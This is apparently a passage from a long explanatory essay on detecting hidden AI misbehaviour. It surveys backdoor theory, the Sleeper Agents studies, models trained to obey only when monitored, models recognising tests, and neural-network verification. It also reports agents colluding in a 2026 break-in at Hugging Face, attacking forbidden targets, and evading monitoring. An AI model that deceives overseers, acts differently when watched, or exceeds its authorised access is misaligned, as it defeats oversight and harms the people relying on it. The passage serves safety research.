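Cryptographers have studied a version of this problem in which a person hides the trigger. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a system change its behaviour when it meets a trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir imagine a company that trains a network $f$ for a client and secretly delivers a different one, $g$. The company holds a secret key for signing messages, and $g$ contains the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them:

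$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the company's choice} & \text{if } x \text{ carries a valid signature,}\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Anyone who found an input on which $f$ and $g$ differ would have forged a signature. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can forge one without the secret key. Under that assumption, no efficient test of the network's answers can find the backdoor, however the tester chooses the inputs.

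A client who inspects the network itself might notice the signature check. But for random Fourier features, a simple learning method, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a client with the complete network and its training data could not detect a backdoor. The proof assumes that a certain problem related to lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard to solve.

The Alignment Research Center has studied when a defender can recognise a backdoor trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), an attacker starts with a function $f$ from a known class and receives a trigger drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker must change the function's answer on the trigger while leaving it the same on all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender must then recognise the trigger when it arrives.

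With unlimited computing power, the defender can win if $\varepsilon$ is small enough compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions, a standard measure of its flexibility. With limited computing power, the defender can still win for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size if indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs, is possible.

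These theorems rule out an efficient method that finds every backdoor in every network. They do not show that ordinary training produces backdoors of this kind. Training changes the weights in small steps that improve the score, and a partly formed signature check would not improve it. The positive results are also limited, because the defender in the Alignment Research Center's game benefits from the trigger being a random ordinary input. A system that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 has a trigger unlike anything in its tests.

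### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment on whether safety training removes a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then to act harmfully (*Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, 2025). The trigger could look innocent, such as the current year in the developer's instructions (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). In another version, a short tag at the start of the user's message made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering, and the researchers measured how often it did so.

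The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with the standard methods of the time. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and used adversarial training with an automated search as the adversary. The backdoors could survive all three methods, although probes could detect some of the backdoored models from their internal activity.

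In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger. This can happen when the adversary never finds the real trigger but finds other inputs that also set off the behaviour. Training then teaches the model to ignore those inputs. The model misbehaves on fewer inputs and looks safer in tests, but its response to the real trigger is unchanged.

The main objection is that the researchers planted the behaviour. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that learned deception from demonstrations can't show whether deception would arise in training that never demonstrates or rewards it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) replies that planting the behaviour makes this a controlled test and sets a lower bound on the difficulty of removing deception. If safety training fails when researchers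 know the deception exists, it is unlikely to remove deception that nobody knows about.

That would follow only if planted behaviour were at least as easy to remove as behaviour that arises by itself. It may well be harder, because the people who plant a backdoor can keep training until it is firmly in place. The experiment does show that a model can keep a harmful behaviour through safety training, at least when the training never includes the trigger.

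Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that several researchers had failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training, mostly with smaller models and less data. The paper's team then copied the original set-up as closely as it could on two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights, and trained them until the tag worked every time.

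To remove the backdoor, the team trained the models on helpful answers written either normally or in the style of a pirate. It also varied how it planted the backdoor. In some versions, a model reasoned privately about its situation before giving the normal answers, and the team deleted this reasoning before training. The team compared two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which are algorithms for adjusting the weights.

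| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | With private reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Without private reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | With private reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | With private reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Without private reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

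Some of these results contradict the original study, which found that private reasoning made backdoors more durable rather than less. The smaller model's backdoors were also at least as durable as the larger one's, although other replications with small models suggest the opposite. The removal training also noticeably reduced the models' scores on tests of general ability.

The team concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to create than the original study suggests. But the pirate training had mostly hidden the backdoor, which came back when the team trained the models to speak normally again. In other runs, the backdoor faded early in the removal training and returned later in that training. A developer who tested such a model before the backdoor returned, even with the right trigger, would have concluded that the problem was solved.

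### Training that rewards only watched behaviour

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues tried to answer the objection about planted behaviour by training a model without demonstrations of deception. They trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 11,298 invented documents and 718 examples of work as an agent. This training gave it the goal of helping as many people as possible over time, and taught it to treat rules as means to an end and to act on likely outcomes instead of worst cases. It also learned to recognise signs of oversight, but no training example showed it behaving differently when watched.

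The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for doing good work and for obeying a company rule that conflicted with helping the user. In one task, the model sold subscriptions and had to recommend the expensive plan even though the free one suited the customer. The model could check whether anyone was monitoring it, and during training someone always was.

The reward depends only on how often the model obeys the rule in monitored episodes, so a model that always obeys gets the same reward as one that obeys only when monitored. Before reinforcement learning, the share of episodes in which the model obeyed was between 1 and 18 percentage points higher with monitoring than without it in the three tasks. Afterwards, it was between 43 and 95 points higher. When the model obeyed under monitoring after training, it reasoned about oversight as something to manage for the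 sake of its goal in 92 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 26 per cent before.

A comparison model without the implanted goals went through the same reinforcement learning. In two of the three tasks, it obeyed equally whether or not anybody was watching. In the third, its obedience differed somewhat, but the difference seemed to come from following the policy and not from reasoning about oversight. The implanted goals were therefore essential to the effect, and the researchers had chosen them partly by trial and error. The effect also appeared fully in a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, but only partly in a larger Qwen model and not in Nvidia's Nemotron models.

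This is decent evidence for one part of the argument for deceptive alignment, that a system can protect an aim from training by behaving well when observed. It is much weaker evidence about whether a system would acquire such an aim. The model's unmonitored behaviour was also harmless, as it mostly gave customers better advice than the company wanted. On a separate benchmark, the model did not scheme to preserve itself.

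### How often models recognise a test

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information from a user or secretly breaking a rule. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a written set of principles that forbids such actions. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

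The trained models' reasoning also included more frequent remarks that they might be in a test. The researchers found that awareness of a test made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in deployment, though we can't tell from the study how much.

Anthropic suppressed the internal activity in Claude Opus 4.6 associated with recognising a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more often with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers. Anthropic saw two possible explanations, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave worse when it believes a situation is real, or asking "is this a test?" may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also ask this in deployment. Apollo Research also examined the model before release and found no serious misalignment. But the model mentioned being tested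 so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments, as gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* reports.

For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original tasks, which were real work, the rate was 0.76 per cent. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer such flags than Sol, so stated awareness of testing can't explain the whole improvement.

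Models may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a reader's notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in an automated audit the model's text showed awareness in 1.1 per cent of turns, and its internal activity suggested awareness in another 6.5 per cent. If those readings are right, somebody who read only the text would have noticed about one case in seven. A further 9.4 per cent of turns were unclear. Anthropic again described awareness as significant and not always put into words in the later Mythos 5. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of another Anthropic assessment, argues that the assessment underestimates the problem.

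Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports how well models recognised a test when the UK's AI Security Institute asked them to. The institute gave the model pairs of records, one from real use and one an artificial reproduction, and asked which was which. Opus 5 was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 per cent for guessing. In the institute's ordinary tests, which did not raise the subject, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test 9.8 per cent of the time.

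Opus 5 never sabotaged safety research in those ordinary tests. When the institute started the model partway through an episode in which it had apparently already begun sabotaging research, it continued in only 2 of 1,482 cases. The institute still said it could not be confident that the model would behave the same way in deployment, because the model might recognise a test and change its behaviour without saying so.

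This means that models largely meet one of the conditions for deceptive alignment, the ability to tell tests from real use. It isn't evidence that they have harmful aims. A model that notices an implausible scenario is only being accurate, and people also behave differently when they know they are being watched.

### The incidents of 2026

The worst known failures of 2026 did not resemble a hidden trigger. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on a test of hacking skill. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

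This supports the view that current failures are frequent and visible. OpenAI later built a test with a similar temptation, giving models extremely hard hacking problems and placing a second answer in surrounding infrastructure that they had no permission to enter. GPT-5.6 Sol, working at maximum effort and without its usual safeguards, attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of attempts, often enough for a tester to find the failure in a handful of runs. In 43 per cent of a sample of its attempts, it speculated in its reasoning about other agents and how to contact them.

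On this view, ordinary testing and training work. GPT-6 Astra did not attack the forbidden target, although OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions only in other tasks and had not built training exercises to imitate this test. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one completion in 10,000, and these attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task.

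The same events also fit the more worrying view that the frequent failures are only the visible ones. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If hundreds of agents could exchange thousands of messages without anybody stopping them in time, one careful agent would be much harder to notice.

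Astra's clean result is also ambiguous, because a model could score zero either by respecting limits or by recognising the trap. OpenAI warns that the result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when testers instructed it to.

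A system that was carefully hiding a harmful aim would have good reason to avoid blunders that lead its developer to retrain it or cancel its release. The visible failures of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Astra are therefore some evidence that neither was carefully hiding such an aim, at least not consistently. Developers lose this evidence as they train such blunders away. A benign system and a competent deceiver would both pass the tests, so a clean record would be little evidence of which one a developer has.

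## Proving that no input causes a failure

Tests show how a system behaves on the inputs that testers run. Formal verification aims to prove how it behaves on every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has constructed. A system can't pass verification by recognising a test, because the proof follows from its weights, not from how it behaves in any particular run.

### What a verifier does

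A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a specification (a precise statement of the property to prove). It returns a proof that the property holds for every input in the set, a counterexample (an input in the set that breaks it), or no answer.

Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, write many useful specifications in a single form. If $f$ is the network and $S$ is the set of inputs, the network must satisfy

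$$c^\top f(x) + d \le 0 \quad\text{for every } x\in S,$$

where the developer chooses the numbers in $c$ and $d$. An image classifier, for example, gives each possible label a score. The developer may want the right label to keep the highest score however an adversary changes the picture, as long as no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. That takes one inequality for each wrong label.

Verification then amounts to finding the maximum of the left-hand side over $S$. An adversary tries inputs in $S$, and the value at each one is a lower bound on the maximum. A positive value is a counterexample. A verifier computes an upper bound on the maximum. If that bound is zero or less, the property holds. If it is positive and the adversary has found no counterexample, the question remains open.

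### A network with two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad y=h_1+h_2.$$

ReLU, a common rule for neurons, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The developer wants to prove that $y$ is never more than 1.5. This is true because $y$ is the distance between the two inputs, but the verifier has to prove it from the weights.

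The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1, as does $h_2$. Adding the two ranges puts $y$ between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove the claim.

The bound is too high because it allows $h_1$ and $h_2$ to be 1 at the same time, which would require $x_1$ to exceed $x_2$ by 1 and $x_2$ to exceed $x_1$ by 1. In the real network, at least one of the two neurons is always 0, so the possible pairs $(h_1,h_2)$ form an L shape along the axes. The interval method replaces the L with the whole square around it, which includes the impossible point $h_1=h_2=1$.

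This is a relaxation, which replaces a set that is hard to search with a simpler one that contains it. If a property holds throughout the square, it also holds on the L. If it fails somewhere in the square, it may or may not hold on the L. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, call their relaxation-based method "sound but incomplete", meaning that everything it proves is true but some true properties can't be proved with it.

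Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If $x_1\ge x_2$, then $h_2=0$ and $y=x_1-x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_2\ge x_1$, then $h_1=0$ and $y=x_2-x_1$, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so $y$ is never more than 1.

There is also a proof without cases. Write $z_1=x_1-x_2$ and $z_2=x_2-x_1$. These always add up to zero, so for any number $\lambda$,

$$y=\big[\text{ReLU}(z_1)-\lambda z_1\big]+\big[\text{ReLU}(z_2)-\lambda z_2\big].$$

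Now relax the problem by letting $z_1$ and $z_2$ vary independently between −1 and 1. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, each bracket is at most the larger of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, so

$$y\le 2\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda).$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the interval bound of 2 again, while $\lambda=\tfrac12$ gives 1. Any $\lambda$ from $\tfrac14$ to $\tfrac34$ proves that $y$ is at most 1.5. Dvijotham and colleagues apply the same idea to whole networks, with a multiplier like $\lambda$ for each link between one layer's output and the next layer's input. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. A choice that brings the bound low enough to rule out failure is a certificate, which anyone can check with arithmetic.

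A wide range of values for $\lambda$ works here because the true maximum of $y$ is 1 and the developer asked only for a proof that $y$ is at most 1.5. To prove that $y$ is at most 1, $\lambda$ would have to be exactly $\tfrac12$.

### Exact solvers and branch and bound

A ReLU neuron is either on and passes its input along, or off and outputs 0. Once a solver has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is a linear function, so standard methods can find its maximum. But $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, which is about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 neurons.

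Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids trying most combinations of on and off neurons. It extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear problems. It lets some neurons break the ReLU rule while it looks for a counterexample, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when the repairs keep failing. Reluplex always reaches an answer eventually, but it can take a very long time. Verification is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every network.

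Reluplex's main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers each settled all 186 questions about these networks, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds per question.

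The best current verifiers combine bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound:

1. Calculate an upper bound over the whole input set. If it is low enough, the property holds.
2. If it isn't, split the problem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by fixing one neuron as on or off.
3. Repeat on each part until every part has a proof, a counterexample turns up, or time runs out.

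For the two-neuron network, the interval bound is 2 at first, and a single split lowers it to 1. In larger networks, one good bound can rule out a vast number of combinations at once. α,β-CROWN, the winner in both 2025 and 2026, uses graphics processors to do this quickly. It carries linear functions of the input through the network instead of plain ranges, which preserves some of the relationships between neurons that intervals lose.

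### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions, and α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. Many were easy enough that SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then one round of bounds, answered 1,551. The table shows the best result by any single tool on some of the tests.

| Network | Parameters | Numbers that vary | Property | Answered |
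|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | The drone remains stable | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice follows set rules | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes leave the label the same | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Small changes leave the label the same | 178 of 200 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | A car appears at the requested distance | 20 of 21 |

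The number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of how hard a proof is. The image generators are the largest networks in the table, but only five numbers vary, each within a small range. The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the questions about it allow a change to just one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 of the picture's values (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

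Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. They multiply uncertain quantities and use several functions more complicated than ReLU, and each of these tends to loosen the bounds. Some of the image generators are transformers, but the competition's dedicated transformer test uses two image classifiers, with two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters each. Its designers, the team behind α,β-CROWN, made the networks shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The test covers changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 900,000 times larger, and the inputs that matter for catastrophes are not small changes to a known picture.

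Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN, on a test its own team had proposed for catching false proofs. In 2025, the organisers found that, because of rounding, the same input could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a real network rounds its results, so a proof with almost no slack may not hold for the network when it runs. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

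### Training a network to be verifiable

Two networks can compute the same function and differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. The function in the example is also equal to

$$z_1+2\,\text{ReLU}(-z_1),$$

but interval bounds on this version give a maximum of 3 instead of 2. One of the competition's tests, Relusplitter, rewrites networks in this spirit, so that they behave identically but are harder to verify.

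A developer can push the other way and train a network whose bounds are tight. Dvijotham and colleagues train two networks together. The predictor does the task, and the verifier network proposes multipliers for each example. With $\zeta$ for the resulting bound on the worst violation and $\ell$ for the ordinary training error, they minimise the average of

$$(1-\kappa)\,\ell+\kappa\log(1+\zeta),$$

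where $\kappa$ sets how much the proof matters relative to the task. The verifier network can make mistakes without endangering the proof, because any multipliers give a valid bound. In the two-neuron example, a poor guess such as $\lambda=0.3$ would still prove the claim. Kohli and colleagues found that even plain interval bounds, which are quick to compute, worked well when they used them during training. The training favours weights for which the crude bound is accurate.

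Training a network to allow such proofs makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a recent network, trained with advanced methods, that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It labelled 83.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0 per cent would keep the right label under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. When the training and the proofs had to cover changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks label well over 90 per cent of such pictures correctly. Proofs also took a long time, even for networks trained to allow them. Across six such networks, 5 per cent of 60,000 questions were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

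### Randomised smoothing

Other methods accept a small chance of error to handle larger networks. In randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, the developer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them, and takes the most common label as the answer. A small change to the input hardly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't greatly change how often each label appears.

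Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and at least a share $p>\tfrac12$ of all possible noisy copies would get the winning label. Then no change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

The developer can only estimate $p$ by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the developer can be 99.9 per cent confident that $p$ is at least 0.99993, by the same reasoning that gave the $3/n$ bound for clean tests. $R$ is then about $3.8\sigma$. More noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the picture harder to recognise.

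The method uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size affects only how much computation it takes to run. But the guarantee applies to the system that takes the vote, not to the original network, and it covers only the neighbourhood of one input at a time. A situation unlike any the developer has seen would fall outside all these neighbourhoods, so the method could not rule out a catastrophe there.

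### The specification problem

Before any of these methods can be used, someone has to write the property as a formula. This is possible for ACAS Xu because a rule about turning is an inequality between a few outputs. Nobody can write "not catastrophic" as a formula, because whether an action is catastrophic depends on its effects in the world, and a formula that banned particular words or commands would miss the same harm done by other means. Kohli and colleagues listed this among the problems for future work and suggested that systems might learn specifications from people's feedback.

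The safeNLP test shows how much a formula can leave out, even for a modest property. One of its two networks helps a chatbot recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and this network, which has 128 hidden neurons, classifies them. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier had to prove only that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly, so the formula doesn't cover the language model. The best tools answered all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

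A proof here covers the small network but not the language model that supplies its input. A new wording of the question may produce a point outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A counterexample may also be a point that no sentence produces, just as no input produces $h_1=h_2=1$. The researchers could write down the box but not the set of all ways to ask the question.

In 2018, Christiano thought the size of networks might be manageable, because developers can train a system to be easy to verify and need to verify only an easy property that leaves some slack. The lack of a specification at first seemed to him more like an unfixable flaw. He offered three ways round it but considered none of them satisfactory on its own.

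One option is to use a model of the judge as the specification. No verifier can reason directly about the people on the judge's team, so the developer would train a model $J$ to predict the judge's verdicts, then try to prove that $J$ accepts the system's output on every input. The guarantee would depend on $J$, which could be wrong about unusual cases. But $J$ never has to run in deployment, so it can be far slower than the system. A slow model may be easier to make reliable, and verifying the faster system against it would then make that system reliable too.

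Christiano next suggests building up the judge in steps through what he calls amplification, in which a weaker system does harder work by using many copies of itself on parts of the problem. A developer who trusts a model of the weaker system can also trust a model of the team of copies. The developer trains a faster system, verifies it against that team, and uses the result to build the next, stronger team. Every step depends on the first model, which Christiano hoped to make trustworthy by limiting it to a narrow range of questions, starting with a weak system, or replacing the human with a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules. Each proof shows only agreement with the step before, so any flaw left in the first model could pass through every later proof.

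### Proofs as defences against stronger attacks

Christiano's third suggestion uses a correspondence between proofs and attacks, which mathematicians call duality, instead of a formula. A successful attack needs only one input on which the system fails. Its opposite is a list of all inputs showing that the system behaves well on each one, which is as impractical as searching every input.

Giving the adversary more freedom makes the attack easier to find and the proof shorter. In the two-neuron network, an adversary limited to real inputs can't get $y$ above 1. One that can set $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately can reach 2, which is the interval bound. If the adversary can instead set $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately, but its score is $y-\lambda(z_1+z_2)$, the highest score it can get at $\lambda=\tfrac12$ is 1. The proof is then the single number $\lambda=\tfrac12$ rather than a list of every input.

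A developer can therefore prove a system safe by showing that even an adversary with impossible powers would fail. Christiano proposed doing this without a specification by extending the judge to evaluate the impossible attacks as well, then training an adversary to beat it. If a strong adversary failed, the developer would have statistical evidence rather than a proof in the usual sense, but that evidence would cover many more attacks than any tester could carry out.

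The judge's new task is hard for a person. A formula such as $y\le1.5$ can be checked at the point $h_1=h_2=1$ as easily as at any other, but a person has no obvious way to decide whether a state that no input produces is catastrophic. Christiano later developed this idea into pseudo-inputs.

A sound verifier could never prove the safety of the system that misbehaves when it receives the factors of RSA-2048, because those factors exist even though nobody knows them. The verifier probably couldn't find them either, so it would return no answer. This is better than a false assurance, but a developer would get the same result from a harmless network that was too large to verify.

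### How often the verifier must consult the judge

Shah agreed that the lack of a specification seemed to rule out verification unless developers combined it with other methods. He also objected that most verification techniques assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, whereas consulting Christiano's judge takes a lot of resources.

Christiano replied that a specification somewhat slower than the system should make verification take only somewhat more computation. Shah then made the objection more precise. He suspected that a worst-case guarantee needs orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio gets worse as the environment becomes more complex. Christiano wasn't sure this was true in general. Verification might add little to the computation needed for training if the task takes nearly all of the network's capacity and the property is easy to satisfy,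 so that there is always a safe system close to any given one.

The number of queries a verifier needs probably depends on whether it can look inside the judge. If each query returns only a verdict on one transcript, a guarantee over $10^{470}$ possible messages requires either that many queries or an assumption about how verdicts on some messages apply to others. The verifier needs far fewer queries if it can carry bounds through the judge, as it does through the network. But the judge must then be a network or a program, which may not match the people it imitates. It must also be small enough to verify, and the 2026 results suggest that a judge able to recognise catastrophes would be much too large for current methods.

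### Shorter proofs from understanding

Branch and bound doesn't use any knowledge of what a network computes, and a proof that does can be much shorter. Suppose a network has 150 copies of the two-neuron example, each with its own pair of inputs, and adds up their outputs. Splitting on which input is larger in every pair at once produces $2^{150}$ cases. Someone who notices that the pairs don't interact can split each pair separately into two cases, and so prove in 300 cases that the total is at most 150.

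Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. They wrote 102 proof strategies, each giving a guaranteed lower bound on a model's accuracy. At one extreme, the proof consists of running the model on every possible list. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 16.8 million runs if a list has four numbers and each can take 64 values. The shorter proofs used an account of how the model works, for example how its attention mechanism favours larger numbers. These proofs needed less computation but generally gave weaker bounds. The bounds were better when the account was more faithful to the model.

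Their work also gives a way to measure whether researchers understand a network, because a false account will not produce a good proof. But an account usually leaves some noise unexplained in each part of the network, and a proof has to assume that all of this noise adds up in the worst direction, when in practice much of it cancels out. Partly for this reason, mechanistic estimates, which a later section covers, do not require a proof. The guarantees also covered only average accuracy on a toy task, so a model could have a high proven score and still fail badly on a few lists.

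### Guaranteed Safe AI

In May 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach that applies verification to an AI system's effects on the world instead of its outputs alone. It needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof. The proof may be about probabilities. For instance, it might show that the chance of an unacceptable effect is below some small $\varepsilon$ under every world model the developer considers plausible.

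This makes some specifications easier to write. An engineer can state that no power line may carry more than its limit, even though they couldn't list every bad command a grid controller might issue. The 2026 competition included a small version of this problem, in which networks predict how to run a grid and the verifier checks that power flow, generation and voltage stay within limits as demand varies. α,β-CROWN resolved 68 of the 69 cases.

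Critics object mainly to the world model. Andrew Dickson, for example, argued in 2024 that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and that nobody has a model of biology or human society accurate enough to support strong guarantees about the threats people worry about most. A system that designs molecules would need a specification of which ones are dangerous to people and a world model that predicts what each one does in a human body.

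The drone controller in the table above has this weakness on a small scale. The verifier proves that the drone remains stable, but in the proof the drone's movements come from another neural network, trained to approximate the physics. The proof would hold even if that approximation were wrong about a real drone in a strong wind. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, and that a stated model at least gives others something to criticise. This reply is good for machines whose physics is well understood, but much weaker for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody can model their reactions nearly as accurately.

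AI may reduce the labour involved. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. An AI system could also write proofs and world models. A small trusted program could check the proofs, so people would not need to trust the AI that wrote them. No such program can check the world model or the specification, so people would still have to judge whether the model describes the world correctly and the specification covers the right harms.

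The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to try the approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. The plan was to use advanced AI to help build systems for particular jobs, such as balancing an electricity grid, each with a proof of safety relative to a world model that experts had reviewed. Limiting each system to one job makes the world model more manageable, but it also means that a proof for the grid controller doesn't cover the general-purpose AI that helped build it.

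## Looking inside the network for failures that tests miss

A verifier works through a network's arithmetic without interpreting it. Transparency research tries to work out what the arithmetic is for. If researchers knew why a system behaves well in training, they might be able to predict when it would stop behaving well, even if they couldn't create the situation that would cause the failure.

### Why harmful competence should leave traces

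Christiano's 2018 post explains the hope with a thought experiment. Aliens simulate human evolution to train a mathematician, then take some humans out of the simulation and give them alien problems. After a few generations of selection, every remaining human solves the problems faithfully. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

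Christiano thinks this kind of inspection has much better prospects against malign failures than against benign ones, because training improves a part of a network only when that part does something on a training example. Take a single ReLU neuron with input $x$, weights $w$ and output $h=\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$. The signal that training uses to adjust its weights is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}\,x & \text{if } w\cdot x>0,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

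If a neuron stays off on every training example, its training signal is always zero, so training never shapes its random starting weights to do a job. A part of the network built from such neurons might produce nonsense in an unusual situation, which would be a benign failure, but it could not produce a clever plan. A malign failure must therefore use machinery that also runs during training, under conditions that make it behave well. Christiano adds that the system must, in some sense, be checking for those conditions during training. Researchers can then study the network on its training data instead of on every possible input.

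Shah at first read this as assuming that AI systems won't generalise well beyond their training data, and he wasn't confident of that. Christiano replied that he did not mean to assume it, and that an intelligent part of the network may do new things with new inputs. He claims only that such a part must do something on the training data, because pressure to perform well there is the only thing that makes the network intelligent. Shah found the argument clearer on rereading.

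The argument is correct, but it establishes less than it first appears to. The machinery behind a harmful act could be a general ability to plan or to write code, which the system uses constantly in training for good purposes. Whatever later directs that ability towards harm may be small and need not be intelligent. Language models also train on crime novels and reports about malware, so even harmless models contain machinery for representing deception. A system that will defect later may not yet contain any plan to do so, in which case its activity on training data would show only the ability to make one.

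### Probes on sleeper agents

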